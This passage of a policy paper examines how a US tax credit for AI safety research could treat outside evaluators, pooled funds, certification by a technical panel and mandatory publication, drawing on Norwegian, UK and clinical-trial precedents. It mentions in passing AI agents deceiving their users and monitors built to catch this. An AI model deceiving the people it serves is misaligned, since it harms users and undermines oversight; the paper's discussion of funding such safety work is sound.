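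This credit does not require the company to have any right to the results, so Congress has already rewarded companies for funding research they do not control. But the research must have no specific commercial objective, and a test of a chatbot before its release plainly has one. The example treats the university's work as ordinary contract research because that work concerns the company's own products.

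### Why only one side can claim

Tax Notes explains that when one party pays for research and another does it, Congress wanted only one of them to get the credit. National Law Review's *The IRS Achievement* gives the example of a carmaker that pays a specialist for battery research. The carmaker claims the credit if it has a right to the results and must pay even if the research fails.

The funded-research exclusion limits what the specialist can claim. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, which still applies despite its title. A specialist that keeps no substantial rights in the work cannot claim at all, and one that does keep them can claim only for costs above the payment. If a for-profit evaluator kept the right to reuse its methods and had $13 million of otherwise qualifying costs on the $12 million contract,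 it could count $1 million.

Neither side can claim the credit when the researcher gives up all substantial rights and is paid only on success. The regulation does not treat payments that depend on success as funding. One sentence in the IRS audit guide says the opposite, so drafters should work from the regulation here.

### Rights in the results and freedom to publish

Section 41 credits a developer's payment to an outside evaluator only if the developer has a right to the findings. That right need not be exclusive, so a contract can let the developer use the results and leave the evaluator free to publish them. An evaluator is most useful to the public when it can publish findings the developer dislikes. But the weakness of section 41 is that the developer gets the same credit if the contract lets it delay or suppress the report.

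Developers can influence the outside evaluators they pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as working under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and as dependent on the goodwill of companies that can affect the timing, scope and publication of their work. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, which gives them an interest in the subject but also first-hand knowledge of these contracts.

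An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money may still depend on good relations with them. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. In early 2026 it assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report, and METR published one covering all four, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before planned publication, for notice rather than approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected the process. For example, METR offered companies a "silent exit" and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

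A tax credit cannot make a developer invite a critical evaluator back. It can stop paying the full amount for contracts that give the developer control:

A company may count the full amount it pays an independent organization for AI safety research under a written agreement made before the work begins. The agreement must require payment whatever the organization finds, give the company a right to use the results, and leave the organization free to choose its methods and publish its conclusions. The company may correct errors of fact and require the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, but the organization may disclose that it removed something. An organization is not independent if the company owns any part of it, or paid it within the past two years to help design the system or safeguard it is testing.

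The last condition comes from the Enron scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped design and risked losing large fees if it objected.

AI evaluators can face the same conflict. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's conclusions, or test the model by their own methods, from those who add expertise or extra staff to the developer's team. Biologists who help the company write its tests for weapons risks are doing useful research, but they are not independent assessors. Payments to them should count at the ordinary 65 percent.

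### Whether outside work deserves a higher rate

Outside evaluators do not report to the managers who want to release the model. Their work also spreads more easily, since an evaluator that develops a deception test for one developer can use it on another developer's model, and a university trains students who may work anywhere. But if only 65 percent of contract spending qualifies, a $1 million contract earns the company a $162,500 credit, compared with $250,000 for $1 million of its own researchers' wages. This difference gives the company a reason to keep its testing in-house.

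The objection to a larger credit is that it would make evaluators more dependent on the firms they test. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to evaluators who rely on one company's repeat business, hold its shares or hope to work there. They cite findings that such incentives bias financial auditors toward management. The credit would also do nothing for METR, which would have to compete for staff with evaluators whose customers got a subsidy. METR already competes with developers for staff, as elizabethbarnes notes in a forum post.

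The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. More money might therefore raise their prices at first more than it increases testing.

Counting payments for independent work in full, at the same 25 percent rate as wages, is a reasonable compromise. The company then saves the same amount per dollar whether it pays its own staff or an outsider. A higher rate for outside work, say 35 percent, would be too generous, because a developer could move its safety team into a friendly nonprofit, hire the team back and collect the extra credit.

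### Gifts and pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose to make evaluators less dependent on developers by having developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Evaluators who work with a single company would rotate after a set period.

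Such contributions would not qualify for the section 41 credit as contract research, because the company buys no particular research and has no right to the results. The credit for energy research consortia, by contrast, covers contributions as well as contracts if at least five unrelated payers support the consortium in the same year and none supplies more than half of the money.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes the nearest existing model for AI. The fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic partners, and it has made two rounds of grants. It might have enough payers to pass a version of the energy test, but the energy rule requires a consortium to conduct research, and this fund pays others to do it.

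Its management has also changed in a way that matters for independence. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the developers' own industry body now manages the grants. A gift should therefore count only if the fund's managers are independent of the contributors:

A company may also count a cash contribution to a fund for AI safety research. At least five unrelated contributors must support the fund that year, none may give more than half of the money, and neither the contributors nor an organization they control may choose the recipients.

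The $3 million gift in line F went to a fund that meets these conditions, so all of it counts.

### Model access and free computing

Developers often help evaluators without paying them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given METR model access and free tokens, the units in which companies sell model use. METR discloses on its website that the free tokens are "significant".

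Tokens that a developer gives to an outside evaluator do not count as a basic research payment, which must be in cash, or as a contract research expense, because the developer has not paid anyone. A safety credit could count them at production cost, as with synthetic data. If the tokens cost $600,000 to produce and would sell to customers for $2 million, the credit would be $150,000, compared with $500,000 at the customer price.

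The funded-research regulation uses fair market value for property that a researcher receives. If tokens count as property, a for-profit evaluator might have to subtract $2 million from its own claim while the developer counted $600,000. The statute should use the production cost for both amounts.

Giving an outside evaluator access to a model should not in itself qualify for the credit. Letting an evaluator read a model's private reasoning costs the developer little money. It puts the developer's secrets and reputation at risk, but a tax official can't value either. The developer can still claim the wages of engineers who build secure access for a research project.

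### Evaluators in London

The exclusion of foreign research is stricter for contracts than for staff. The 80 percent rule for wages also covers employees who do some of their work abroad, but no similar rule applies to contracts. If the evaluator did $9 million of the $12 million contract in London, only 65 percent of the remaining $3 million, or $1.95 million, could count.

Many evaluators work in London, and a rule that excluded their work would leave American developers with fewer evaluators to choose from and make rotation harder. Congress may reasonably worry that the IRS cannot inspect a foreign firm's records. It could exempt independent evaluations of models offered to Americans from this rule if the developer supplies those records itself.

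The case for exempting grants for general research is weaker because American universities can do much of that work. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million created by the UK's AI Security Institute (Business Today, 2026). Only the share of such a contribution that the fund spends on research in the United States should count.

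### What line F is worth

The example assumes that everyone paid under line F worked in the United States and that both contracts meet the proposed conditions.

| Payment | Amount | Counts under section 41's rules | Counts under the proposed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's contract | $12 million | $7.8 million | $12 million |
| University contract | $5 million | $3.25 million | $5 million |
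| Gift to a research fund | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
| Total | $20 million | $11.05 million | $20 million |
| Credit at 25 percent | | $2,762,500 | $5 million |

If the company insisted on a veto over the evaluator's report, only 65 percent of that contract would count, and the company would lose $1.05 million of credit.

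## Who certifies doubtful claims

Under any of these definitions, someone has to decide whether doubtful projects qualify. Suppose the company in the example plans to spend $12 million next year on an agent monitor, which watches AI agents for signs that they are deceiving their users. The company will run the monitor on its own agents and sell it to other businesses. It calls this work safety research, but an inspector might call it product development, and up to $3 million of credit depends on which classification is accepted.

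Whoever certifies a doubtful claim has to decide whether the work is AI safety research and whether the company spent what it claims. Tax inspectors routinely check spending, but few of them can judge research on deception by AI systems. Congress could leave both decisions to the IRS, give the IRS expert advisers, have a technical agency approve projects in advance, or accredit private firms to certify them.

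### The tax authority alone

Under Section 41, a company claims the research credit on its return and learns whether the IRS agrees only if there is an audit, often years later. It can take a dispute to the IRS's appeals office and then, within 90 days of a formal notice, to the Tax Court. The company can start research without waiting for approval, but it commits its money before anyone rules on whether the project qualifies. The IRS may also struggle to find staff who can make that judgment. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the Treasury and the IRS, mentions a shortage of AI-trained staff following budget cuts.

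An advance ruling would give the company an earlier answer. The UK has offered one for years, and HMRC accepts later claims consistent with what it agreed, according to James Cowper Kreston's *Advance assurance for R&D tax relief* (2026). Very few companies use the service; BDO's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* puts the number of applications at about 80 in 2023–24. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) reports that only small and medium-sized companies claiming for the first time are eligible, and that some told the government they saw the service as an early opportunity for HMRC to reject them.

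In May 2026 HMRC began a 12-month pilot that also accepts small companies that have claimed before. These companies can ask about up to two difficult points, such as whether a project counts as research, and HMRC aims to answer within 40 days (Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026)).

Canada introduced a similar process in April 2026. A company can submit up to three planned projects, and the Canada Revenue Agency decides within eight weeks, according to its *Infographic* (2026). Approval lasts up to three years and cuts the time for a later review of the costs from 180 days to 90. A company cannot appeal a refusal, but it can do the work and claim anyway. Approval is fairly weak, since it confirms only that a project "appears to qualify" on the information submitted, as the law firm Miller Thomson points out.

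Canada limits the process to businesses with less than C$25 million in annual income, so neither country's service would help a large AI developer. Yet large businesses with complex projects were among those that told HMRC a ruling before work starts would help them plan.

### Expert advisers and the two American proposals

HMRC also has a panel of six independent experts in fields that include AI. They advise on guidance and do not assess individual claims. This keeps companies' secrets from outsiders who may work for a rival, but it gives caseworkers little help with a project they don't understand. Companies complained to HMRC that caseworkers lacked specialist knowledge.

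Both American proposals leave the decision with the tax authority. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Treasury and the IRS "may consult" other agencies, so they could write the whole definition without asking any AI researchers. Congress could change "may" to "must", but the agencies would still advise only on general rules, not on individual claims such as the one for the agent monitor.

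Haykel expects publication to help, because outsiders could read the research and judge whether the credit was paying for meaningful work. That would be a good check on the whole program, but it would come too late for most individual claims.

Eyal and Arbel would rely on the IRS's experience of judging research claims. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack expertise in AI and need extensive retraining or outside experts. Arbel leaves the attestation and audit of research spending to the companion article, but proposes an "attestation body" to keep a public leaderboard of the companies that solve recognized safety problems first. That body would judge results, whereas an official deciding on the agent monitor has to judge research that may fail.

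### Prior approval by a technical agency

The orphan drug credit in section 45C shows how a technical agency and the IRS can divide the work. A drug company first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its drug as a treatment for a rare disease, usually one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The FDA aims to answer within 90 days. Only tests carried out after the designation earn the credit, and the IRS still checks the costs. The FDA's job is easier than an AI certifier's would be because the FDA can count patients.

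The credit for renovating historic buildings requires more judgment. The owner submits a three-part application to the National Park Service, first showing that the building is historic, then describing the planned work, and finally showing that the finished work followed the plan. State preservation officials review the application first, and the Park Service normally takes about 30 days to review each complete part. An owner has 30 days to appeal a refusal to a senior official. The Park Service certifies whether the renovation respects the building's character, and the IRS handles the financial questions. A safety credit needs a similar check on finished work, because a company could win approval for a deception study and then spend the year making its agents faster.

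Australia makes companies register their research every year with a government board that is separate from the tax office. Registration does not establish that the work qualifies, but a company can ask the board for an advance finding, which binds the tax office for that year and the next two.

In Norway, the Research Council, which also awards research grants, decides whether a project counts as research under the SkatteFUNN tax credit. The scheme gives companies a credit of 19 percent on up to 25 million kroner (very roughly $2.5 million) of research costs a year. The council can approve a project, approve it with limits or reject it. According to the council's *What happens when the application is approved?*, a company normally has three weeks to appeal a rejection. A company with an approved project keeps separate accounts for it, reports on progress every year and claims the credit on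 its tax return.

The Research Council of Norway received 2,644 applications in 2024 and approved 79 percent (Research Council of Norway, 2025). The process is not especially expensive. In *Assessment of administrative procedures and user-friendliness*, Foyn and Lien (2007) put the share spent on administration at 2 percent. They concluded that removing the tax authority from the checks would save little money, because the Research Council would need more staff to replace it.

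Prior approval has not kept out fraud. The Norwegian government's *Høringsnotat* (2026), a consultation paper on changing the scheme, reports that the tax authority checked about 1,150 projects between 2021 and 2025, corrected the claimed costs of about 300, and recovered or withheld 290 million kroner. The authority chose projects that looked risky, so the error rate among all projects is probably lower. Some companies had invented their projects, and others had submitted different applications until the Research Council approved one.

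A safety credit would be less vulnerable to invented projects because a handful of well-known developers would make most of the claims. But a company could easily revise a rejected application and resubmit it, so the certifier should keep every application and show reviewers the earlier versions.

### Private certifiers and false certificates

Norway also uses private certifiers, but only for project costs, which an auditor must certify for each company. Statistics Norway (2007) explains that this let the Research Council decide quickly, because it could concentrate on the research and look less closely at the budget.

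Some auditors signed certificates without checking. The auditors' journal Revisjon og Regnskap (2024) describes several cases that the tax authorities reported to Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, which responded with strict sanctions. In one case Finanstilsynet revoked an auditor's license because it believed the auditor had signed four certificates knowing that the companies did not meet the conditions. Its *Tilsynsrapport* (2024) records that it reversed the decision seven months later, after the auditor appealed with new information. In April 2024 Finanstilsynet revoked another auditor's license after examining six years of certificates.

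Losing a license is a serious threat to an auditor with many other clients. It would matter less to a small firm set up to certify AI safety research for three developers, which would lose a third of its income if it displeased one of them. The US civil penalty for knowingly helping a company understate its tax is $10,000, which is too low when a false certificate for the agent monitor could be worth $3 million.

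If Congress accredits private certifiers, the penalty for signing without making the required checks should rise with the credit. A certifier could owe its fee plus 10 percent of the credit the company wrongly received, or $300,000 if the whole agent monitor turned out not to qualify. Congress could halve the penalty for a certifier that promptly reported its own mistake, since it would otherwise have a strong reason to hide it.

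| Arrangement | When the company gets an answer | Does the answer bind the tax authority? | What a refused company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority alone | After an audit, if there is one | It makes the decision itself | Appeal within the IRS, then go to court |
| Tax authority with an advance ruling | UK target: 40 days; Canada: 8 weeks | In the UK, if the claim matches what HMRC agreed | In Canada, claim anyway |
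| Tax authority with expert advisers | After an audit | No, the advice is only advice | Appeal within the IRS, then go to court |
| Technical agency | Orphan drugs: 90 days; historic buildings: about 30 days for each part | Generally yes on the nature of the work, but not on its cost | Appeal to the agency |
| Private certifier | Before it files its return | No | Hire another certifier |

The main reason not to let private firms decide what counts as safety research is that a company could keep asking different firms until one agreed that its work qualified. Private auditors can still check time records and computing bills, where there is usually a right answer.

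Approval by a technical agency is the best of these arrangements for certifying the research in large projects. The IRS should remain responsible for checking the costs.

### Candidates for the job

The obvious candidate is the federal center that began as the AI Safety Institute. In a comment to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) said the institute had the "requisite technical capabilities" to assess frontier risks. The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites agreements on national security testing that the center signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. So the center has technical staff and some access to the companies' models.

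The center's leadership and remit are unsettled, and its agreements with developers would create a conflict of interest. If it depends on a developer's goodwill for access to models, it may hesitate to refuse that developer $3 million.

NIST as a whole is more stable and has long written technical standards with industry. But it rarely rules on individual companies, and its priorities can also change with the administration's. The Federal Trade Commission, the other agency named in the proposal, knows a lot about misleading claims but is not a research body.

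The administration has considered a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, to create a watchdog for the most advanced AI models. The watchdog would be based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, and would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). President Trump had not reviewed the plan when it became public in July.

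AI developers would have little reason to be strict if they certified each other's claims. None suffers much when the Treasury overpays a rival's tax credit, and each would like the certifier to be generous. Self-regulation can work, and Arbel cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident to instill safety norms. But nuclear operators have a reason to be strict with each other, because an accident at one company harms the rest.

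A new panel inside NIST, with its own staff, is probably the best choice. Congress would set the panel's task by statute and give its members fixed terms, so that a change of priorities at NIST could not abruptly end its work. The panel could borrow testers from the center when needed, but the center would not have to decide who gets the money.

The panel's workload looks manageable. If ten developers each submitted 40 projects a year, the panel would receive 400 applications, about 15 percent of the number Norway's Research Council received in 2024. At $25,000 per review, which allows for much closer attention than a typical Norwegian project gets, the total cost would be $10 million. If each developer claimed $50 million of credit, that would be 2 percent of the credit, the same as the Norwegian figure.

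### Tax secrets, trade secrets and classified work

US law bars the IRS from showing tax returns to other agencies unless a statute allows it, but the panel that approves projects and the IRS, which pays for them, will need to share information. The Norwegian government says that its Research Council and tax authority share little confidential information because they are unsure what the law permits, and that this weakens their checks. When the Research Council did pass on a list of suspicious projects, a large share of those the tax authority selected for checks had broken the rules. Congress should state that the panel and the IRS may exchange applications, project reports and audit findings for the safety credit, and that each must protect what it receives.

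Reviewers will also need to see code and experiment logs that a developer would not send by email. They could read these on the company's premises. Some checks do not require them to see the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety benchmarks inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that keep their contents secret and can prove which program ran. The company could show that its monitor caught 90 percent of deceptive reports in a test without revealing how the monitor works. This would confirm the test result, but a reviewer would still have to read the plan to decide whether the project was safety research.

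A few projects, such as safeguards against biological weapons, may involve classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Outside organizations run these centers for the government, and many of the staff already have security clearances. The panel could send classified applications to these centers.

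*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that AI companies do not yet keep the records that an audit of safety and capabilities work would need. For example, Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6 percent of its research computing relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The panel could make better records a condition of approval, which an inspector who arrives three years later cannot do.

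### Capture, conflicts, delay and fashion

With so few developers, the panel's staff would deal with the same tax departments every month. They might come to see projects as the companies do, or hope to work for one of those companies. A two-year ban on joining a company whose applications they had reviewed would help, and so would funding the panel from the federal budget instead of from fees on approved projects. Each year, the IRS should also send a random tenth of approved projects to experts outside the panel. If those experts disagreed with the panel on a third of them, Congress would know that something was wrong with the reviews.

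Publishing the panel's decisions would let everyone see whether it treated companies alike. Keeping the companies anonymous would be hard, because readers could guess which developer had built a particular monitor. The panel could publish a short statement of its reasons after two years, without the technical details. Companies should know what counts as safety research, since the credit is meant to persuade them to do it. There is a stronger case for secrecy in choosing whom to audit. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* reports that the IRS has refused to disclose details of the AI models it uses for this because taxpayers might learn to avoid selection.

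Finding reviewers without ties to claimants would be difficult. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer, own its shares or receive its grants, and an expert with ties to a rival may be worse than one with ties to the claimant. Reviewers should hold no shares in any frontier developer and have taken no money from the claimant or its direct rivals in the past two years. The claimant should see the proposed names and be able to object to one. These rules would exclude many good people, so the panel would sometimes have to pick a capable computer scientist from a neighboring field.

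Deadlines cause some of the delay. Norway promises a decision the same year on any application that arrives before September 1, and about 70 percent of applications arrive close to that date. The government now wants to drop the deadline and credit only the costs a company incurs after approval. The Research Council had suggested counting costs from the date of application instead.

The Research Council's version suits AI safety better. If costs counted only after approval, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in March might wait until May to start fixing it. If costs count from the application date, it can start at once and risk losing only the credit. The panel should have 60 days to decide, and if it misses that deadline, the IRS should judge the claim in the ordinary way. Automatic approval would be simpler, but companies could then gain by flooding the panel with applications.

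Finally, the panel might favor one school of research. Safety researchers disagree about which methods will work, and a panel full of interpretability researchers might see little point in a project on controlling models that nobody can interpret. The statute should forbid the panel to reject a project because it doubts that the method will succeed. The panel should ask only whether the work is on a listed subject and whether the plan credibly explains how the results could reduce a listed harm. If one of three reviewers finds the explanation credible and gives reasons, that should be enough. This will let some weak projects through, but the company still pays 75 percent of the cost.

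### A threshold for prior approval

Small projects do not justify this much attention. Other countries set low minimums for research relief as a whole. Australia generally gives nothing to companies with less than A$20,000 of research costs, and most figures suggested to HMRC in its consultation were between £10,000 and £25,000. Some respondents warned that companies would inflate their costs to reach a minimum. With a threshold for approval, companies will want to stay below it and may split their projects to do so.

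The rule might read:

A company must apply for approval of any project on which it expects to spend more than $5 million in a year. It may claim for smaller projects without approval, up to a total of $20 million a year for the company and its affiliates. Projects with the same aim and substantially the same staff count as one project. Approval establishes that the work described is AI safety research, and the Internal Revenue Service must accept that finding unless the application was materially false or the company did different work from what it described.

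The $5 million deception monitor and the $5 million transfer limiter would not need approval. A small developer that spent $15 million on several modest projects would never have to apply, although it could if it wanted certainty. The example company could claim no more than $20 million of its $200 million without approval. The total has to cover affiliates so that a group cannot use a separate limit for each company, as it can in Norway. The Norwegian government now plans to replace those limits with one for the whole group.

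### The agent monitor's application

The agent monitor needs approval because it costs $12 million, all of it in wages. The company applies on March 1 and divides the work into three parts. Three reviewers visit the company, read the plan and question the researchers. They decide on April 25.

| Part of the project | Cost | Decision | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding signals of deception and testing them on unfamiliar tasks | $7 million | Safety research | $7 million |
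| Building a customer dashboard and billing system | $3 million | Not safety research | $0 |
| Making the monitor cheaper to run | $2 million | Safety and commercial purposes that cannot be separated | $500,000 |
| Total | $12 million | | $7.5 million |

The reviewers do not count the planned sales against the company, because a monitor that other businesses use protects more people than one that only the company uses. The sales matter only for the third part. A cheaper monitor is more profitable, but it also lets customers check everything an agent does instead of a small sample. The reviewers cannot separate the two benefits, so the 25 percent rule for such methods applies.

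The company thinks the whole $2 million should count. It has 30 days to ask for three new reviewers. If they agree with the first three, the company can still claim the full amount and defend the claim in the Tax Court, but the extra $375,000 of credit may not justify the legal fees.

If the company accepts the decision, it can expect a credit of $1.875 million. The following year it files a short report on what the researchers did, and the IRS compares the report with their time records. Suppose the inspector finds that $1 million of the staff time assigned to the first part was spent on the dashboard. The approval covered research on deception, so it does not protect that spending, and the credit falls to $1.625 million. If the company knowingly misdescribed the work, it also faces the civil fraud penalty of 75 percent of the tax it underpaid because of the fraud, or up to $187,500.

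## Requiring publication of results

If the panel approves the agent monitor, its reviewers and the IRS will know what the company's researchers found, but other developers may never learn of it. The ordinary research credit does not require publication, and a company can meet the OECD's transferability criterion with internal records.

The case for requiring publication is stronger for a safety credit. Suppose five developers each spend $5 million working out how to detect deception, and each keeps its method secret. The Treasury would pay $6.25 million in credits for five versions of the same discovery. If the first developer published its method, the other four could adopt it and spend their $20 million on something else.

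Publication also lets outsiders check what the Treasury paid for. Tax returns are confidential, so without published results the public could not tell whether a project called "deception research" had much to do with deception.

### The proposed condition

The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies publish what they find so that other AI developers can use it, though they could redact details for security reasons. Haykel adds that publications would have to meet standards that the authorities running the credit would write.

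The proposal sets no deadline for publication, does not specify who would approve redactions, and sets no consequence for a company that claims the credit and never publishes. A drafter would have to add these provisions.

Requiring publication also creates a timing problem. A company that uses the calendar year must file its tax return by mid-October of the following year at the latest. If a project runs for three years, the company may have nothing to publish when it files its first two returns. The statute should therefore let the company claim the credit before publishing and require it to repay the credit if no report appears.

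### What publication can cost

Some findings would help attackers if published. Suppose the red team in line C finds ten ways to make an AI agent leak customers' data, and engineers fix six of them. Publishing the other four would show thieves how to steal the data. The company can often delay publication until it has fixed a flaw, but a list of questions that the biology safeguard fails to block could stay dangerous for years, because other developers' models may have the same gaps.

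Companies that publish also lose trade secrets. If keeping the $5 million deception monitor secret is worth more to the company than the $1.25 million credit, the company will do better to refuse the credit. This should be uncommon for pure safety research, which few customers pay for separately. It is a bigger problem for mixed projects like line B, where rivals could use a full account of the preference training to make their models more helpful. The duty to publish should cover only the safety research in such a project.

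Researchers often don't write up failures. A team that spends $2 million finding out that a method cannot detect deception saves other developers that money only if it publishes the result. But if officials judged companies by their number of publications, a company could split one study into five thin papers. Requiring one report per project, whatever the result, would address both problems.

### How much frontier developers publish

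The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts nine AI companies' publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It leaves out research focused on capabilities, papers on hallucinations, and the reports companies release with new models.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
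| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but safety research in general has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the conferences it covers. The two counts use different definitions, but they suggest that most public safety research now comes from outside the companies that build the most capable models.

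It is much harder to say how much research companies withhold. The Future of Life Institute found no publications from Z.ai but credits it with some safety research built into its products, so at least some work stays private. Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how many papers the company held back. Strauss and colleagues found that, excluding Meta, DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell more between 2020 and 2024 than that of any other institution they compared, but those papers cover much more than safety.

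Companies have become more secretive about their models too. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models or how long they trained them. Many younger companies have never made a habit of publishing. Roughly Daily quotes a report on a July 2026 preprint that found more than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion had never led a scientific paper.

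Even the published work is hard to count. Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title, and found that the share of Anthropic's posts about safety was falling. A commenter pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. A public register of subsidized projects would avoid this problem, because anyone could compare the projects companies started with the reports they published.

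### What happened when Congress required drug trial results

The United States already has a register like this for medical research. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. It exempts the earliest drug trials and some other studies.

Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that the law probably covered. Sponsors had posted results within 12 months for 13.4 percent of them, and at any time for 38.3 percent. Those figures probably understate compliance, because a closer look at a sample suggested that 45 percent of the industry-funded trials did not have to report. Nobody could be sure who was breaking the law until regulators clarified it in a rule that took effect in 2017, ten years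 after Congress passed the law.

With the clearer rule, researchers could measure compliance properly. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, used repeated downloads of the whole register between March 2018 and September 2019. It identified 4,209 trials whose results were due, after excluding 666 with official permission to delay.

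| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-industry sponsors. Sponsors with many trials did better still. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, says large companies have a good record because they have departments for this kind of work. That is encouraging for a credit that a few large AI developers would mostly claim. But DeVito and colleagues also found that once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

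The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, after a warning, a formal notice and 30 days to comply. If it had done so for all 1,523 missing trials, the fines could have reached about $15 million a day. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices, the earliest dated April 2021, and no fine. The threat of a fine does seem to work when the FDA uses it, since UAEM, which campaigns for access to medicines, reports that sponsors have usually complied after a notice.

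In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its analysis found no results for 29.6 percent of the studies that very probably had to report them. According to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*, some of the reminders seem to have gone to sponsors with valid delays or results under review.

One group of trials, those supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs, had a much better record. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials covered by the law, compared with 10 of the 101 trials that predated its requirements. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were unpublished and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation, while all 72 positive trials were published accurately. All 6 of the later trials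 without a positive result were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the law caused the change, and six trials are very few. But these sponsors wanted something from the FDA, and most posted their results within 30 days of getting it. A company claiming a tax credit also wants something from the government. The statute should make the credit depend on the report, so that no official has to decide whether to start a case.

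Posted results may still be inaccurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020) compared the register with articles on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of them. An AI developer should therefore have to report on every measure named in its written plan and explain any change. Otherwise a company whose monitor missed most deceptive reports could publish only its low false-alarm rate.

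### The discovery rule of 2001

The Treasury once tried to limit the ordinary research credit to work that added to a field's knowledge. Its rule, published in the Federal Register (2001) on January 3, required a company to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in its field. Common knowledge meant what those professionals would have learned from a reasonable investigation beforehand. It generally excluded trade secrets, so a company could still claim the credit for work that rediscovered a rival's secret.

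The Treasury tried to make it easier to prove that research went beyond common knowledge. A patent was conclusive evidence. If a company had explained in writing, early in the project, why it expected to go beyond common knowledge, the IRS had to accept the explanation unless it could show otherwise.

Businesses objected anyway. A critic in *Regulations jettison discovery test* warned that companies might move their research abroad. The Treasury suspended the rule after 28 days and proposed dropping the test that December, calling it the "single greatest source of controversy", according to Tax Notes. The final regulations, published in January 2004, do not include the test, and neither does the current text in the eCFR.

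The test had a reasonable purpose. A defender argued in Tax Notes' *Writer Sends Copy of Article on Final Research Credit Regs* that research that passes it is more uncertain, so companies are less likely to do it without a credit. But a company could pass the test without telling anyone what it had learned. An examiner also had to work out what a whole field knew on a particular date. Under a publication rule, the examiner mainly has to check that a complete report exists.

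### Four versions of the condition

Suppose the company has three finished projects. It is willing to publish the $6 million of basic interpretability research in line A. It would publish the $5 million deception monitor after a year of exclusive use, but it will not reveal the design of the $5 million transfer limiter. The table shows the credit under four rules.

| Rule | Basic research | Deception monitor | Transfer limiter | Total |
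|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication at once | $1.5 million | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Full publication within a year | $1.5 million | $1.25 million | $0 | $2.75 million |
| Public summary, with the full report lodged at an agency | $1.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $4 million |
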